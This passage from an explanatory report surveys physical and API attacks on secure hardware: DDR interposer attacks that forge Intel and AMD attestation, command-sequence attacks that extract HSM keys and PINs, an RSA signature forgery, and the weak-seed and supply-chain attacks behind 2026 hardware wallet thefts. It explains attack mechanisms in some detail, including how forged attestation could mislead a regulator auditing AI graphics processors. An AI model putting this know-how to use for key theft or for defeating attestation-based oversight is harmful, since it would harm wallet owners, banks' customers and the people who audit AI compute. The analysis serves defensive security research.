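The attack is especially damaging to SGX because Intel's servers encrypt every enclave's memory with the same key. If the attacker writes a victim's ciphertext back to the same address once that address belongs to the attacker's own enclave, the processor decrypts it for them. Intel (2025) acknowledges that the researchers gained arbitrary read and write access to SGX memory. The attack also broke SEV-SNP.

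WireTap, by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, passively reads memory traffic. It uses a dictionary of ciphertexts, as in the example above, and needs about $1,000 of equipment. The team extracted SGX attestation keys. They told The Hacker News (2025) that an attacker with these keys could "masquerade as genuine SGX hardware" while running the code unprotected. According to Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), both attacks were specific to its third-generation Xeon servers, though that statement covers only Intel products.

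### TEE.fail

Later in October 2025 the WireTap team extended its attack to DDR5 memory under the name TEE.fail. The extended attack also covered Intel's fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors and AMD's newest server processors.

Until then, people who relied on these processors could argue that tapping the memory was too expensive for most attackers. Lee, Jung and colleagues had tapped the memory bus in 2020, in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, to record the addresses an enclave used, which travel unencrypted. Chuang and colleagues cite that paper for a cost of about $170,000. They built their own interposer and recording equipment for under $1,000, using tweezers, simple soldering irons and second-hand parts. The main saving came from using old logic analysers not designed for DDR5.

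The cheap interposer could monitor only one memory channel, but Intel requires at least eight memory modules, with sixteen channels between them, to enable SGX or TDX. The team therefore worked out how the processor divides addresses among the modules, and modified the operating system to put the data they wanted on the right one. They also had to keep forcing data out of the processor's caches, because cached data never crosses the wires, and slow the memory down so that the old equipment could keep up. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) quotes a description of TEE.fail as a three-minute attack, but that can't include building the equipment or learning to use it.

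Intel's attestation for both SGX and TDX depends on one enclave that holds a signing key certified by Intel. Chuang and colleagues extracted this key from machines that Intel's service rated "UpToDate", its highest status. With it they could approve their own attestation keys and sign any SGX or TDX report on a computer with no protection. After the earlier software attacks, Intel could update the firmware and replace the keys. New keys would not help for long here, because the attacker could extract them from the updated machine too.

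One system they broke this way was BuilderNet, which uses TDX to assemble blocks of transactions for the cryptocurrency Ethereum and processes millions of dollars a month. A dishonest operator could see other people's trades before they went through and trade ahead of them. The team also attacked Secret Network, which had already lost its master key to an SGX attack in 2022. This time they got the master key by reading one node's private key from its enclave, without using Intel's attestation keys, so better protection for Intel's own signing enclave would not have stopped them.

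AMD's newest servers have a feature, added in response to earlier software attacks, that hides ciphertext from the hypervisor but not from someone reading the memory bus. Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from a virtual machine on one of these servers, even though its signature code was constant-time.

### The effect on Nvidia's graphics processors

Nvidia's confidential computing is meant to let customers run AI models on a graphics processor without exposing the model or their data to the server's owner. The graphics processor signs its own attestation report, but it works with a protected virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor, so the customer has to trust that processor too.

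Chuang and colleagues forged the report for the Intel side and presented a genuine Nvidia report from another computer as if it came from theirs. They did not extract a key from an Nvidia chip. The customer would see two valid reports while the work ran without protection. The team showed this on two applications built with dstack, a toolkit from the company Phala Network. One hosted programming notebooks and the other was an interface to a language model.

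The same method could deceive a regulator checking whether an AI company's graphics processors run only approved code. To prevent this, each report would need to prove which machine it came from without relying on a key that the operator can extract.

### DDRop

TEE.fail only observes memory traffic, and DDR5 uses a new command format that makes Battering RAM's redirection impractical. In September 2026, researchers including several from the Battering RAM team got around this with DDRop, which makes the memory ignore some of the processor's writes. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), it is the first interposer attack to tamper with DDR5 memory and the first to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system.

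A memory module checks each command for transmission errors. If it finds one, it discards the command and alerts the processor. DDRop's interposer introduces an error into a write command and blocks the alert, so the module discards the write and the processor continues as if the write had succeeded.

Suppose the memory holds an encrypted 7 and the processor tries to replace it with 0. If the write never reaches the memory, the 7 stays there. When the processor later reads that address, it decrypts the 7 without any error, because the ciphertext was made with the right key for that address. Only a freshness check would show that the value is out of date.

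De Meulemeester and colleagues used this to forge attestation on TDX. Each virtual machine has a table that translates its addresses into locations in physical memory, and only Intel's firmware may change it. When the firmware adds a page to the table, it first fills the page with empty entries. The attackers had already placed ciphertext in that page that would decrypt to entries of their choice, and they dropped the writes that should have cleared it. Every time, this let their own virtual machine reach any location in the server's memory.

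Next they changed the launch measurement, the fingerprint of the software a virtual machine started with. TDX keeps it in memory, encrypted with that virtual machine's key. The attackers were changing their own machine's measurement, and that machine used the same key, so they could write the exact value they wanted. They copied in a trusted machine's measurement, and TDX signed a valid report for software the customer had never approved.

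They could also turn on debugging for someone else's virtual machine, much as Fabricked did on AMD servers. That machine has a different key, so they had to overwrite the setting blindly, again with a 50% chance of success each time. After copying the machine's memory, the hypervisor can restore the original data, which leaves the victim's attestation unchanged.

TDX has an optional mode called cryptographic integrity, which attaches a check value to each block of memory. Intel recommended it against redirection attacks such as Battering RAM. It stops DDRop from tampering with someone else's machine, but DDRop can still forge the measurement of the attacker's own machine, because an old copy of a genuine block still passes the check.

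The parts for DDRop cost $159. The interposer costs $75, and the rest is for a small controller board with a $40 microcontroller. The total is per unit in a batch of ten and excludes assembly and research. The research was the expensive part, since it took nine people with rare skills, but they have published the circuit designs, firmware and attack code, so the next attacker can skip most of it.

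| Attack | Memory | What the interposer does | Parts | Result | Products affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | Redirects addresses | Under €50 | Read and write access to SGX memory | SGX, SEV-SNP |
| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | Listens | About $1,000 | SGX attestation keys | SGX |
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | DDR5 | Listens | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys, forged reports, signing keys from an AMD virtual machine | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP; Nvidia indirectly |
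| DDRop (September 2026) | DDR5 | Drops writes | $159 | Read and write access on TDX, forged TDX reports | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP |

All four attacks require access to the inside of the server. DDRop needs only one brief visit, after which an attacker who also controls the hypervisor can do everything else through software. An attacker can use a key extracted with TEE.fail anywhere, but the DDRop hardware has to stay in the machine whose report it falsifies. This is a minor limitation if the attacker owns the machine.

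### Should physical access count?

Intel and AMD say their products are not designed to resist these attacks. Intel pointed to its 2021 paper and declined to list WireTap and Battering RAM in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. It took the same position on TEE.fail. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations, and in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* it gives the same answer to a report from the KU Leuven group.

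Chuang and colleagues accept that the companies published these limits years before the attacks, but they object to how people use the processors. Some blockchain networks let anyone join from anywhere if their machine passes attestation, so a participant may keep the server at home. Other services use the hardware because they don't want to trust whoever runs it.

De Meulemeester and colleagues point out that confidential computing is supposed to protect data even from the cloud provider, which has physical access by definition. They write that a technician or contractor could install an interposer in the data centre, someone could plant one while the server is in transit, or the authorities could compel the provider to give them access.

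A technician with a key to the server room may not control the hypervisor, and would then need an accomplice or a second attack. The provider has both physical access and control of the hypervisor, and so does a government that can give the provider orders. Excluding physical attacks therefore leaves out the attackers with the most power over the machine.

AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes another attack that requires physical access. AMD considers the attack outside its threat model but lists fixes released in December 2025. Chipmakers had fewer options against interposers. Intel has said that new microcode cannot change the part of the processor that encrypts memory.

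### What would close the gap

Bringing back the tree of counters would restore freshness and make repeated values encrypt differently, but it would also bring back the memory use and slowdown that made Intel drop it. Makers could compromise by using a tree only for the most sensitive data, such as attestation keys, launch measurements and address tables. At 8 bytes for every 4-kilobyte page, the address tables for a terabyte of memory take up about 2 gigabytes, four times what SGX protected on PCs. A partial tree should stop the forgeries described above, but an attacker could still watch the ciphertext of customers' own data, as happened with Secret Network.

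Another defence is to put the memory in the same package as the processor, which leaves no slot for an interposer and forces an attacker to open the package to reach the wires. Nvidia's main data-centre graphics processors are already built this way. However, less memory fits in the package. Intel has sold server processors with 64 gigabytes there, a sixteenth of the terabyte it wanted SGX to protect.

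Memory modules could also help defend against interposers. *YAVIN* (2026) proposes that the processor and the module share cryptographic state and authenticate what they send each other. This would require new modules, and the chip on each module would also have to resist tampering.

A dedicated proof checker needs so little memory that it could avoid most of this overhead. A checker of a few hundred lines could keep its working data on its own chip, or use a tree as small as the one in a PC. The proof is public, so it can stay in ordinary memory, but the checker would have to ensure that nobody swaps the approved action for another after the check.

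*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) considers it unrealistic to wait for new hardware and suggests checking who owns existing servers. The owner signs a certificate for each processor's unique identity number, and customers accept attestation only from processors the owner has certified. The extra check takes about five milliseconds. Intel offers something similar for SGX and TDX, and AMD can issue special signing keys to cloud providers.

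Such a certificate stops an impostor from passing off a machine at home as one in a guarded data centre. But Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can physically reach the owner's machines, so the customer has to trust the owner again. If an AI company kept a proof-checking device on its own premises, a regulator could learn from the certificate only that the device belonged to the company.

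## Hardware security modules: strong casings, weaker command interfaces

Interposers work because a server's memory sits on an open circuit board, where anyone who takes off the lid can reach the wires. The best hardware security modules (HSMs) seal the processor, the memory and everything between them in one package with its own battery, and opening the package erases the keys.

### A computer wrapped in an alarm

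The best-documented example is the IBM 4758, a card that plugs into a server. According to the University of Cambridge's *Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758*, it was the first device of its kind to pass evaluation at Level 4, the highest level of FIPS 140-1, an earlier version of the American standard.

A cutaway drawing by Weingart (1999), an IBM engineer, shows an inner cover enclosing the circuit board, surrounded by a tamper-detecting membrane, a layer of hard resin called potting, and a metal shield. The membrane detects drilling much as the sensor mesh on a smart-card chip does, but a battery-powered circuit monitors it even when the server is off.

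Other sensors guard against attacks that don't disturb the membrane. If the voltage or temperature leaves its operating range, the card resets, which should prevent most glitching attacks. If either reaches a level that could damage the card, the card treats this as tampering and erases its keys. A low battery causes a warning, and a dead one counts as tampering. Tech Monitor also lists radiation as a trigger.

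Cold and radiation can make memory retain data that should be erased. Anderson and Kuhn had found a bank's master keys almost intact in a module that should have lost them when its power was cut. Weingart's requirements for the 4758 therefore included erasing the keys successfully even if someone had tried to imprint them on the memory with cold or radiation.

IBM describes its 4758 card as protected for life from the moment it leaves the factory vault. *Building the IBM 4758 secure coprocessor* (Smith, Perez and colleagues, 2001) contrasts this with devices that are secure only between resets by security officers. The Visa module had that weakness, because service engineers could disable its alarm.

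### Never broken, or no break published?

No physical break of the 4758's sealed package is publicly known. That is a good record for a device that went on sale in the 1990s, but someone may have opened one without disclosing it.

Few people outside IBM had much opportunity to try opening a 4758. Tarnovsky could ruin many TPM chips while learning to open one because they cost him pennies each, whereas a 4758 cost thousands of dollars. Researchers who wanted its keys also found cheaper ways to get them. A state laboratory that succeeded would have strong reasons to keep it secret. CalyxOS (2026), a phone operating system project, writes that national intelligence services may be able to extract keys from an HSM they physically hold, but it gives no example.

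Designers of many security devices assumed that static memory keeps its data without power only below −20 °C. In 2002 Sergei Skorobogatov of the University of Cambridge tested modern memory chips and found that some kept data at higher temperatures. A module that erases keys only by cutting the power might therefore leave them readable without its cold alarm going off. Overwriting the memory avoids this if the module has time to finish.

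### Ways around a mesh, and newer enclosures

Payment terminals use cheaper versions of the same defences. In 2008 Saar Drimer, Steven Murdoch and Ross Anderson examined two certified models common in British shops, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme. The protective meshes mostly worked, but they did not cover the line that carried data between the customer's card and the terminal. On the Ingenico, a bent paperclip could reach this line through a compartment the shopkeeper was allowed to open. On the Dione, the researchers reached it with a needle through a small hole they drilled in the back.

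With many British cards of the time, the PIN crossed that line unencrypted, along with enough information to make a magnetic-stripe copy of the card. The industry's rules were meant to make such a tap cost at least $25,000 per terminal. The designers had protected the terminal's own keys much better than the customer's PIN.

Newer designs try to do without the battery, which adds cost and eventually runs out. In 2019 Vincent Immler and colleagues described a cover whose mesh helps produce the key that decrypts the device's secrets. Tiny manufacturing differences give each cover its own pattern of capacitance, which the device measures at start-up to derive the key. Drilling changes the pattern, so the device can no longer derive the key. The team made 115 covers and aimed for protection comparable to Level 3, one level below the 4758.

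Jan Götte and Björn Scheuermann proposed a mesh that spins around the computer too fast for anyone to work on the mesh, with a sensor that detects if it slows down. Even a coarse, cheap mesh could then be hard to bypass, though an attacker might try to get in along the axle, where the parts move slowest. Neither design has the 4758's long history of use, so it is too early to call either one stronger.

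### Permitted commands that add up to a theft

An HSM carries out commands, such as "encrypt this" or "check this PIN", for a computer that its designers don't trust. It is supposed to do this without revealing any keys. Between 2000 and 2002 Ross Anderson, Mike Bond and Richard Clayton, all at Cambridge, showed that a series of permitted commands could still reveal them.

Anderson's first example, from 2000, was an attack on the Visa security module. Banks split important keys between two employees so that neither knew the whole key, and the module XORed the two parts together. Anderson noticed that a programmer could submit the same encrypted part twice. Any number XORed with itself is zero, so the result was an all-zero key. The programmer could then use another command, which banks used to send keys to cash machines, to encrypt the bank's PIN key under the zero key, and then decrypt it.

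The 4758 ran IBM's banking software, the Common Cryptographic Architecture (CCA), which gave every key a type. The card used PIN keys to calculate and check customers' PINs without revealing them. With a data key, it would encrypt any input and return the result. Banks calculated a PIN by encrypting the account number, so anyone who could relabel a PIN key as a data key could work out the PIN for any account.

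The software tried to prevent relabelling by mixing the type into the encryption. When one card sent a key to another, it encrypted the key under a shared transport key XORed with a code for the type. Suppose the transport key is 1100, the code for PIN keys is 0011 and the code for data keys is 0101. The PIN key then travels encrypted under

1100 ⊕ 0011 = 1111.

If someone claims on arrival that it is a data key, the receiving card tries to decrypt it with 1100 ⊕ 0101 = 1001 and gets a useless result. But Bond realised that an employee who loaded one part of the transport key could alter that part by the difference between the two codes, 0110. The receiving card then holds 1010 as its transport key, and

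1010 ⊕ 0101 = 1111.

The card decrypts the PIN key correctly and files it as a data key.

Another attack exploited the software's support for older, weaker keys. A key for the cipher DES has 2⁵⁶ possible values, and the stronger triple DES used a key made of two DES keys. For compatibility, the card also accepted triple-DES keys with identical halves, which are no stronger than ordinary DES keys. It would not export a strong key encrypted under a weak one, but it did not check that a key's two halves belonged together. An attacker who cracked two weak keys could combine a half from each into a key that the card treated as strong, and the card would export its other keys encrypted under it.

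The attacker needed to crack only one of a large set of weak keys, which shortened the search. If the card encrypts the same test value under 16,384 (2¹⁴) different keys, the attacker can compare each guess with all the results at once and should find a match after about 2⁵⁶ ÷ 2¹⁴ = 2⁴² guesses. Clayton and Bond carried out a version of this attack with about 20 minutes' access to a 4758, one employee's permission to combine key parts, a $995 circuit board and two days of searching.

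IBM replied that banks' physical safeguards and authorisation procedures would stop such an attack in practice, and released corrected software in February 2002. The reply has some merit, since the attacker had to be an insider with a particular permission, but banks bought HSMs largely to protect against insiders.

The 4758's Level 4 rating did not cover the software at fault, a banking application that ran on top of the card's other software. The only software named in NIST's *Certificate #35*, which records the rating, is Miniboot, which starts the card and checks what it loads. NIST's *Certificate #121* adds the operating system, but not the banking application, and rates Miniboot and the operating system together at Level 3 overall, with Level 4 for physical security.

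In 2003 Bond and Piotr Zieliński found that some HSMs also leaked PINs through the command for checking them. The HSM derived a PIN by encrypting the account number and converting hexadecimal digits from the result to decimal ones, using a table that the caller supplied with each request. An attacker could send a table that turned 7 into 1 and everything else into 0, then ask whether the PIN was 0000. A "yes" meant that the hexadecimal digits used for the PIN included no 7. With well-chosen tables, an attacker needed an average of 15 questions instead of 5,000 to find a four-digit PIN. Bond and Zieliński estimated that a dishonest employee could collect about 7,000 PINs in a half-hour lunch break.

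A proof-checking device would be open to a similar trick if the caller could choose the safety rule along with the proof. The device would check each proof correctly, but possibly against a different rule from the one that was meant to be enforced.

### A remote takeover

The Cambridge attacks used commands that worked as their designers had specified. In 2019, Gabriel Campana and Jean-Baptiste Bédrune of the wallet maker Ledger found ordinary programming mistakes in an HSM that let them take it over remotely. Loeb (2019) reports in *Researchers Discover Way to Hack Hardware Security Module* that an attacker could get complete access to the module's keys and other secrets. The researchers did not name the HSM's manufacturer, but said that major banks and cloud providers used its products.

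The HSM accepted commands through PKCS #11, a standard interface for cryptographic devices from smart cards to HSMs (Campana and Bédrune, 2019). Customers could also write programs to run inside this HSM. Campana and Bédrune used that feature on their own unit to examine its internals, then sent malformed requests to its command-handling code until they found some that corrupted its memory. The same requests also worked when sent from the computer outside the HSM, without a password.

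They also found a flaw in how the HSM checked signatures on new firmware, which let them install their own firmware with a back door that survived later updates. The maker released fixes, but an owner whose HSM had already been compromised could not rely on them, because the firmware installing the update might be the attacker's. The casing gave no protection because no stage of the attack involved touching it.

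### Forging signatures without the key

In September 2026 a team led by the University of California San Diego forged an RSA signature that appeared to come from an HSM, without extracting the private key. The attack uses the fact that multiplying two RSA signatures gives the signature of the product of the two signed values.

In the small RSA example used earlier, *n* is 187 and the public exponent is 3. The signature of 2 is 161 and the signature of 3 is 75. Their product is 12,075, which leaves remainder 107 when divided by 187. Since 107³ leaves remainder 6 when divided by 187, 107 is a valid signature of 6, even though the key holder never signed 6.

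With real keys, an attacker can rarely write a useful message as a product of a few numbers that the HSM has already signed. Joux, Naccache and Thomé found a way round this in 2007. The attacker collects signatures on a huge number of values, each a small number added to a fixed constant, then uses techniques from the fastest factoring methods to connect the desired message to them. This is easier than factoring *n* by any known method. Schneier (2026) points out in *New Attack Against RSA* that the 2026 team's contribution was to implement the idea, which took 1,380 core-years of computation over five months.

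The conditions are demanding. The key was 1,024 bits long, a size that American standards no longer allow for new signatures. The HSM also has to sign about 4 billion numbers of the attacker's choice, according to Antipov's *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* (2026). At 10,000 signatures a second that would take nearly five days, and an owner who checked the logs should notice. But the attacker can collect the signatures before deciding what to forge, so cutting off access afterwards may not prevent a forgery.

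In November 2026, cryptographers from Google DeepMind, San Diego and the French institute Inria reported that two AI agents had repeated the computation in under four days, using 391 core-years. Antipov attributes most of the saving to better code and organisation. The agents wrote about 33,500 lines of code and corrected their own errors, but they had up to 300,000 processor cores. They also used a software stand-in for the HSM and a test problem known in advance, so this was not a second attack on a real device. Factoring the same key directly would take an estimated 500,000 to 1 million core-years.

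According to Schneier, the attack works only on signatures without padding, the fixed formatting that normally surrounds a message's hash. The November work weakens that reassurance. Some HSM commands add the padding but let the caller supply the rest, and Antipov reports that the padding stops hindering the attack once the caller controls at least 65 of the 128 bytes. A common 32-byte hash is well below that. The DeepMind team estimates that its new method makes even this case about 1,600 times easier than before, but has not tried it on keys of realistic size. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure.

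The attack does not work if the HSM computes the hash itself, because the caller can no longer choose the number the HSM signs. A proof-checking device could easily do this, since it has to read the proposed action anyway.

Owners can also expose a key while trying to work around an HSM's restrictions. Many HSMs reject certain public exponents, including ones that customers need for signing SGX enclaves. *RSA Signatures Under Hardware Restrictions* (Joye and Michalevsky, 2018) proposed transforming the exponent into one the HSM accepts. *On the Dangers of RSA Exponent Transforms* (Lau, Shea and Heninger, 2025) showed that, for small public exponents, the transformed exponent reveals the entire private key.

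### Would formal analysis have caught these attacks?

Formal analysis would have caught some of these attacks. In 2005 Paul Youn, Ben Adida and colleagues, including Bond and Anderson, wrote an HSM's commands as logical rules and used a theorem prover to search for any sequence of commands that could reveal a secret. The program rediscovered all of Bond and Anderson's attacks that relied purely on combining commands, although the people who built it already knew what it should find.

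A 2010 test is stronger evidence because the products' flaws were not known in advance. Matteo Bortolozzo, Riccardo Focardi and colleagues built a tool that worked out which PKCS #11 commands a device supported, searched a model of those commands for attacks, and tried any it found on the device. It extracted keys from 9 of 17 commercial security tokens. The other 8 were safe largely because they had very limited functionality.

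But such models usually treat encryption as unbreakable, so they would miss Clayton and Bond's two-day search for a weak key. A model that assumes only the key holder can produce a signature would also miss the RSA forgery, although mathematicians have known since the 1970s that RSA signatures can be multiplied to make new ones. The PIN-checking attack never reveals a key, so detecting it requires measuring how much information each answer gives away. The mistakes Campana and Bédrune found were in the program rather than in the design of its commands, and detecting those requires verifying the code.

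A proof checker's main command would be much easier to analyse than a bank HSM's commands, so most of the risk would come from its other commands. Operators would need these to load the signing key, replace it after a false alarm erases it, update the software and change the safety rule when the law changes. Bond's attack on the 4758 began with a command for loading keys.

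## Cryptocurrency hardware wallets: what attackers did when the prize was over $100 million

A bank can cancel a stolen key and often reverse a fraudulent payment, but nobody can do either for Bitcoin. Anyone who has the private key to some coins can send them anywhere. Many owners therefore keep their keys in a hardware wallet, a small device that signs payments without revealing the keys to the owner's computer. In 2026 thieves stole more than $200 million from owners of two brands of hardware wallet.

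### Twelve words and two designs

During setup, a wallet picks a random number, often called the seed, and displays it as a recovery phrase of 12 or 24 ordinary words. The words come from a list of 2,048, so each stands for 11 bits. Twelve words hold 132 bits, of which 128 are random and 4 help catch copying mistakes. Bitcoin Well's *Bitcoin entropy explained* gives 128 bits as the design target for a 12-word phrase.

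The wallet puts the recovery phrase through 2,048 rounds of hashing and calculates all the owner's private keys from the result. The owner writes the words down and can enter them into another wallet if the first one breaks, but a thief who has the words can do the same. For extra protection, the owner can add a passphrase, which produces a different set of keys and does not have to be stored in the wallet.

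Trezor's first two models, the One and the Model T, had no secure element and kept the seed in an ordinary microcontroller. The company wanted anyone to be able to inspect its design, but makers of secure elements usually demand confidentiality. The French company Ledger keeps the seed in a secure element, which also signs the payments.

Coldcard, a Bitcoin-only wallet made by the Canadian company Coinkite, combines the two designs. According to thecharlatan's *A practical supply chain attack on the Coldcard*, a secure chip holds the PIN and some of the secret data behind the keys, and an ordinary microcontroller signs the payments.

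### Glitching a Trezor

The microcontrollers in these early Trezors have three levels of protection against reading their memory through the debugging port. The highest level closes the port. The middle level lets an engineer read the working memory but not the permanent memory. In December 2018 Thomas Roth, Dmitry Nedospasov and Josh Datko showed that a voltage glitch during start-up could lower a Trezor One from the highest level to the middle one. The wallet copied the seed from permanent memory to working memory during a firmware update, and the team read it there. Trezor changed its firmware to stop this, but could not fix the microcontroller.

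In January 2020 Kraken Security Labs, part of a cryptocurrency exchange, extracted the encrypted seed from the permanent memory of both models. The attack required 15 minutes of physical access to the wallet and several hundred dollars of equipment. Kraken estimated that criminals could mass-produce devices to carry it out for about $75 each. The seed was protected by the owner's PIN, which had at most nine digits and which Kraken considered trivial to guess. A strong passphrase would have protected the coins.

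The hardware hacker Joe Grand used a similar glitch to recover about $2 million in cryptocurrency from a Trezor One after its owners, the entrepreneur Dan Reich and a friend, forgot the PIN. They had guessed wrong 12 times, and the wallet would erase itself after 16 wrong guesses. The wallet's old firmware copied the seed and PIN into working memory whenever it started. Grand practised on other Trezors for about three months, then read the PIN from Reich's.

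Trezor's newer models include secure elements. In 2025 Ledger Donjon, which belongs to Trezor's main competitor, reported that the microcontroller in one of these models, the Safe 3, was still vulnerable to glitching. A thief could no longer use glitching to get the seed, but someone who handled the wallet before its sale could use it to replace the wallet's software.

### Lasers against Coldcard's secure chips

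In 2020, Hériveaux, a researcher at Ledger Donjon, attacked the Microchip secure chip in the Coldcard Mk2 wallet. Without inside knowledge of the design, Hériveaux found that a single laser fault made the chip skip a permission check and output protected data. The Mk3 used a newer Microchip model that made two checks. In 2021, Hériveaux defeated both with two laser faults during one command.

To carry out these attacks, someone had to possess the wallet, open its chip and use an expensive laboratory. The Donjon's later attack on the RP2350 used about $250,000 of equipment, which gives a rough idea of what these attacks cost. Courdesses built a laser for under €1,000, so a cheaper laser might also work, but nobody has shown that one can break these chips.

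The Coldcard Mk4 has two secure chips from different makers, which Bitcoin DIY identifies as Microchip's ATECC608B and Maxim's DS28C36B. The Donjon broke the Maxim chip with a laser but did not get the seed. Coinkite replied that the Mk4 keeps the seed in the other secure chip, encrypted with a key that an attacker can obtain only by breaking both secure chips and the main processor. This is a good defence against a thief with one stolen wallet, who would have to break all three chips without ruining any of them.

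### How Coldcard's seeds became guessable

Grand's best-known recovery after the Trezor relied on a flaw in software rather than hardware. Grand and a colleague, Bruno, spent months studying the password manager RoboForm to recover a lost wallet password. *Breaking a Password Manager* (Schneier on Security, 2024) recounts that RoboForm had based its "random" passwords on the computer's date and time, so anyone who knew when RoboForm had generated a password could work out what it was. Coldcard had a similar flaw.

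Until March 2021, Coldcard wallets got their seeds from a hardware random number generator in the microcontroller. That month Coinkite, which makes Coldcard, switched to a new cryptographic library. The code for the hardware generator stayed in the firmware, but the code that created seeds stopped using it.

*Predictable RNG Fallback and 32-Bit Reseed in COLDCARD Firmware*, an analysis by the payments company Block, traces the mistake to a faulty safety check. The check was supposed to stop the library from compiling if the hardware generator was switched off, but it tested only whether the generator's setting existed, not whether it was on. Coinkite had set this to "off" because it had written its own code for the generator. MicroPython, on which the firmware is built, then supplied a software generator under the same name, and the firmware compiled without any warning.

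A software generator calculates its numbers from a starting value, so anyone who knows that value can calculate the same numbers. This one started from the microcontroller's serial number, a fast timer and a clock. The library combined its output with that of a second generator, but the second started from constants in the public source code. The firmware also hashed the result, which did not help because an attacker can hash each guess too.

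On the Mk2 and Mk3, the timer had 80,000 possible values. The clock could show any of the 86,400 seconds in a day, each divided into 256 parts. For an attacker who knows the serial number and how many random numbers the wallet has already generated, that leaves at most

80,000 × 86,400 × 256 ≈ 1.8 trillion

possible seeds, or about 2⁴¹. Coinkite's *Technical Deep Dive into the Entropy Issue* (2026) estimates about 40 bits of effective randomness for these models and 72 bits for the later Mk4, Mk5 and Q.

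Suppose an attacker can test a million seeds a second by calculating the first few addresses each would produce and looking for them in Bitcoin's public record of transactions. The table shows how long it would take to try every seed at that rate, and with a million times as much computing power.

| Randomness | Possible seeds | At a million a second | At a trillion a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 13 days | 1 second |
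| 72 bits | 4.7 × 10²¹ | 150 million years | 150 years |
| 128 bits (intended) | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 10²⁵ years | 10¹⁹ years |

On average, the attacker would find a 40-bit seed after about six days, halfway through the search. AkitaOnRails' *Exploiting Coinkite's RNG Egregious Problem* (2026) describes the Mk3 as the easiest model to attack, because its secure chip added no randomness to the seed.

The actual search may have been much shorter. Block's reading of the code suggests that the clock on a Mk2 or Mk3 probably has the same value every time the wallet is switched on. Someone who knows the serial number would then have only the 80,000 timer values to try, which would take less than a tenth of a second at the same rate.

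Even an attacker who knows nothing about the wallet might need only 72 minutes to find its seed, because the generator merges the serial number and the timer into one 32-bit number. That is enough time to try all 4.3 billion possible values. The attacker can compare each result with every Bitcoin address at once, so a single search would cover every Mk2 and Mk3 that had generated the same number of random values before creating its seed. Block did not test the full attack on real wallets.

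The later models were better protected because Coinkite had added randomness from the secure chips as "a backup to a backup". The firmware collected 32 bytes from one chip and 8 from the other, hashed them together, and used only four bytes of the result. Those four bytes make the search up to 4.3 billion times longer. But Coinkite's 72-bit estimate also assumes the attacker doesn't know the timer and clock values. According to Block, an attacker who did know them would have at most 32 bits to search, which would again take about 72 minutes. If the firmware had used 16 random bytes in a suitable generator, the seeds would have had the intended 128 bits.

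### The Coldcard thefts

The thefts began on 29 July 2026. The Hacker News (2026) reports that one sweep emptied 1,196 addresses in 41 minutes and took 1,082.65 bitcoin, worth about $70.2 million. Bitcoin Optech (2026), a technical newsletter, reported that several developers had immediately reproduced the attack with help from frontier AI models. By 4 August, Galaxy Research estimated that at least 15 separate attackers were using the flaw. Fortune (2026) reported that investigators had not linked the thefts to any group.

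One victim had kept a Coldcard in a bank's safe-deposit box and never connected it to the internet. Galaxy Research reports that the victim lost 18.25 bitcoin, worth over $1 million, in seven minutes. Physical security did not protect the coins because the thieves could calculate the key without having the wallet.

CoinLab's *Coinkite Publishes Coldcard Postmortem* (2026) gives the total as 1,778.84 bitcoin from more than 8,600 addresses, worth about $115 million at the price during the 41-minute sweep. By mid-November Coinkite had matched reports of losses to 242 customer accounts, about 0.2% of its estimated users, though it believes the real number is higher. *Why the latest Bitcoin hack hurt more than most* (Roberts, 2026) puts Coldcard's share of the hardware wallet market at under 2%, so the same mistake by a leading brand could have cost far more.

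Coinkite released corrected firmware on 31 July, but an update cannot strengthen an existing seed. Owners had to create a new one and move their coins before thieves took them. Those who had added at least 50 dice rolls when they created their seeds were safe, because each roll adds about 2.6 bits of randomness and 50 rolls add 129. A strong passphrase also helped. Some owners required signatures from several wallets for each payment, but this did not protect them if all the wallets had the flaw.

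A proof-checking device with the same flaw would be worthless no matter how well its casing resisted drills and lasers, because anyone who knew its public key could search for the matching private key.

### Fifteen reviews and the question of AI

Coldcard's source code was public, yet at least 15 independent reviews between 2021 and 2026 missed the flaw. Coinkite says reviewers had confirmed that the firmware contained the hardware generator's code, but not that the seed function used it. The mistake lay between two outside components, and most reviews focused on Coinkite's own code and the cryptography. Simple tests of the output would probably have missed it too, because the software generator's numbers looked random.

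Coinkite initially said it had to assume that someone had used AI to find the flaw. In its November postmortem, it said that nobody knows who the thieves were or how they found the flaw. According to CoinLab, the postmortem contains no evidence that they used AI.

The flaw had been public for five years, so a person could have noticed it at any point. Coinkite's *Adding to the Public Record on Our Ongoing Investigation* reports that the company later tested its code with frontier AI models, including Kimi K3, Claude Fable and Codex 5.6, and none of them found the flaw. An AI-assisted review a few weeks before the thefts had also missed it. The attackers could still have found it with AI, because the result may depend on what the user asks the model to examine. Bitcoin Optech's report is better evidence that AI made the flaw easier to exploit once people knew about it.

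Coinkite now advises other companies to focus AI reviews on the places where separate components meet. It also believes that many Bitcoin projects need an immediate review now that such powerful AI models are available.

### The Ledger implants

A thief can also tamper with a wallet before its owner receives it. Thecharlatan found that anyone could return a used Coldcard to its factory state, which Coinkite had said was impossible, and then resell it with altered software. The thieves who targeted Ledger in 2026 added hardware instead.

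On 9 October, owners of Ledger wallets in Southeast Asia began reporting that their money was missing. Ledger traced all the cases it could confirm to CryptoBilis, an authorised reseller based in Malaysia. Zorz (2026), in *Hidden implant in Ledger hardware wallets linked to $93M theft*, reports suspected losses of more than $93 million. Zetter (2026), in *Who Is Planting Backdoors in Ledger Crypto Wallets?*, gives a figure of about $102 million from some 315 accounts, an average of over $300,000 per account.

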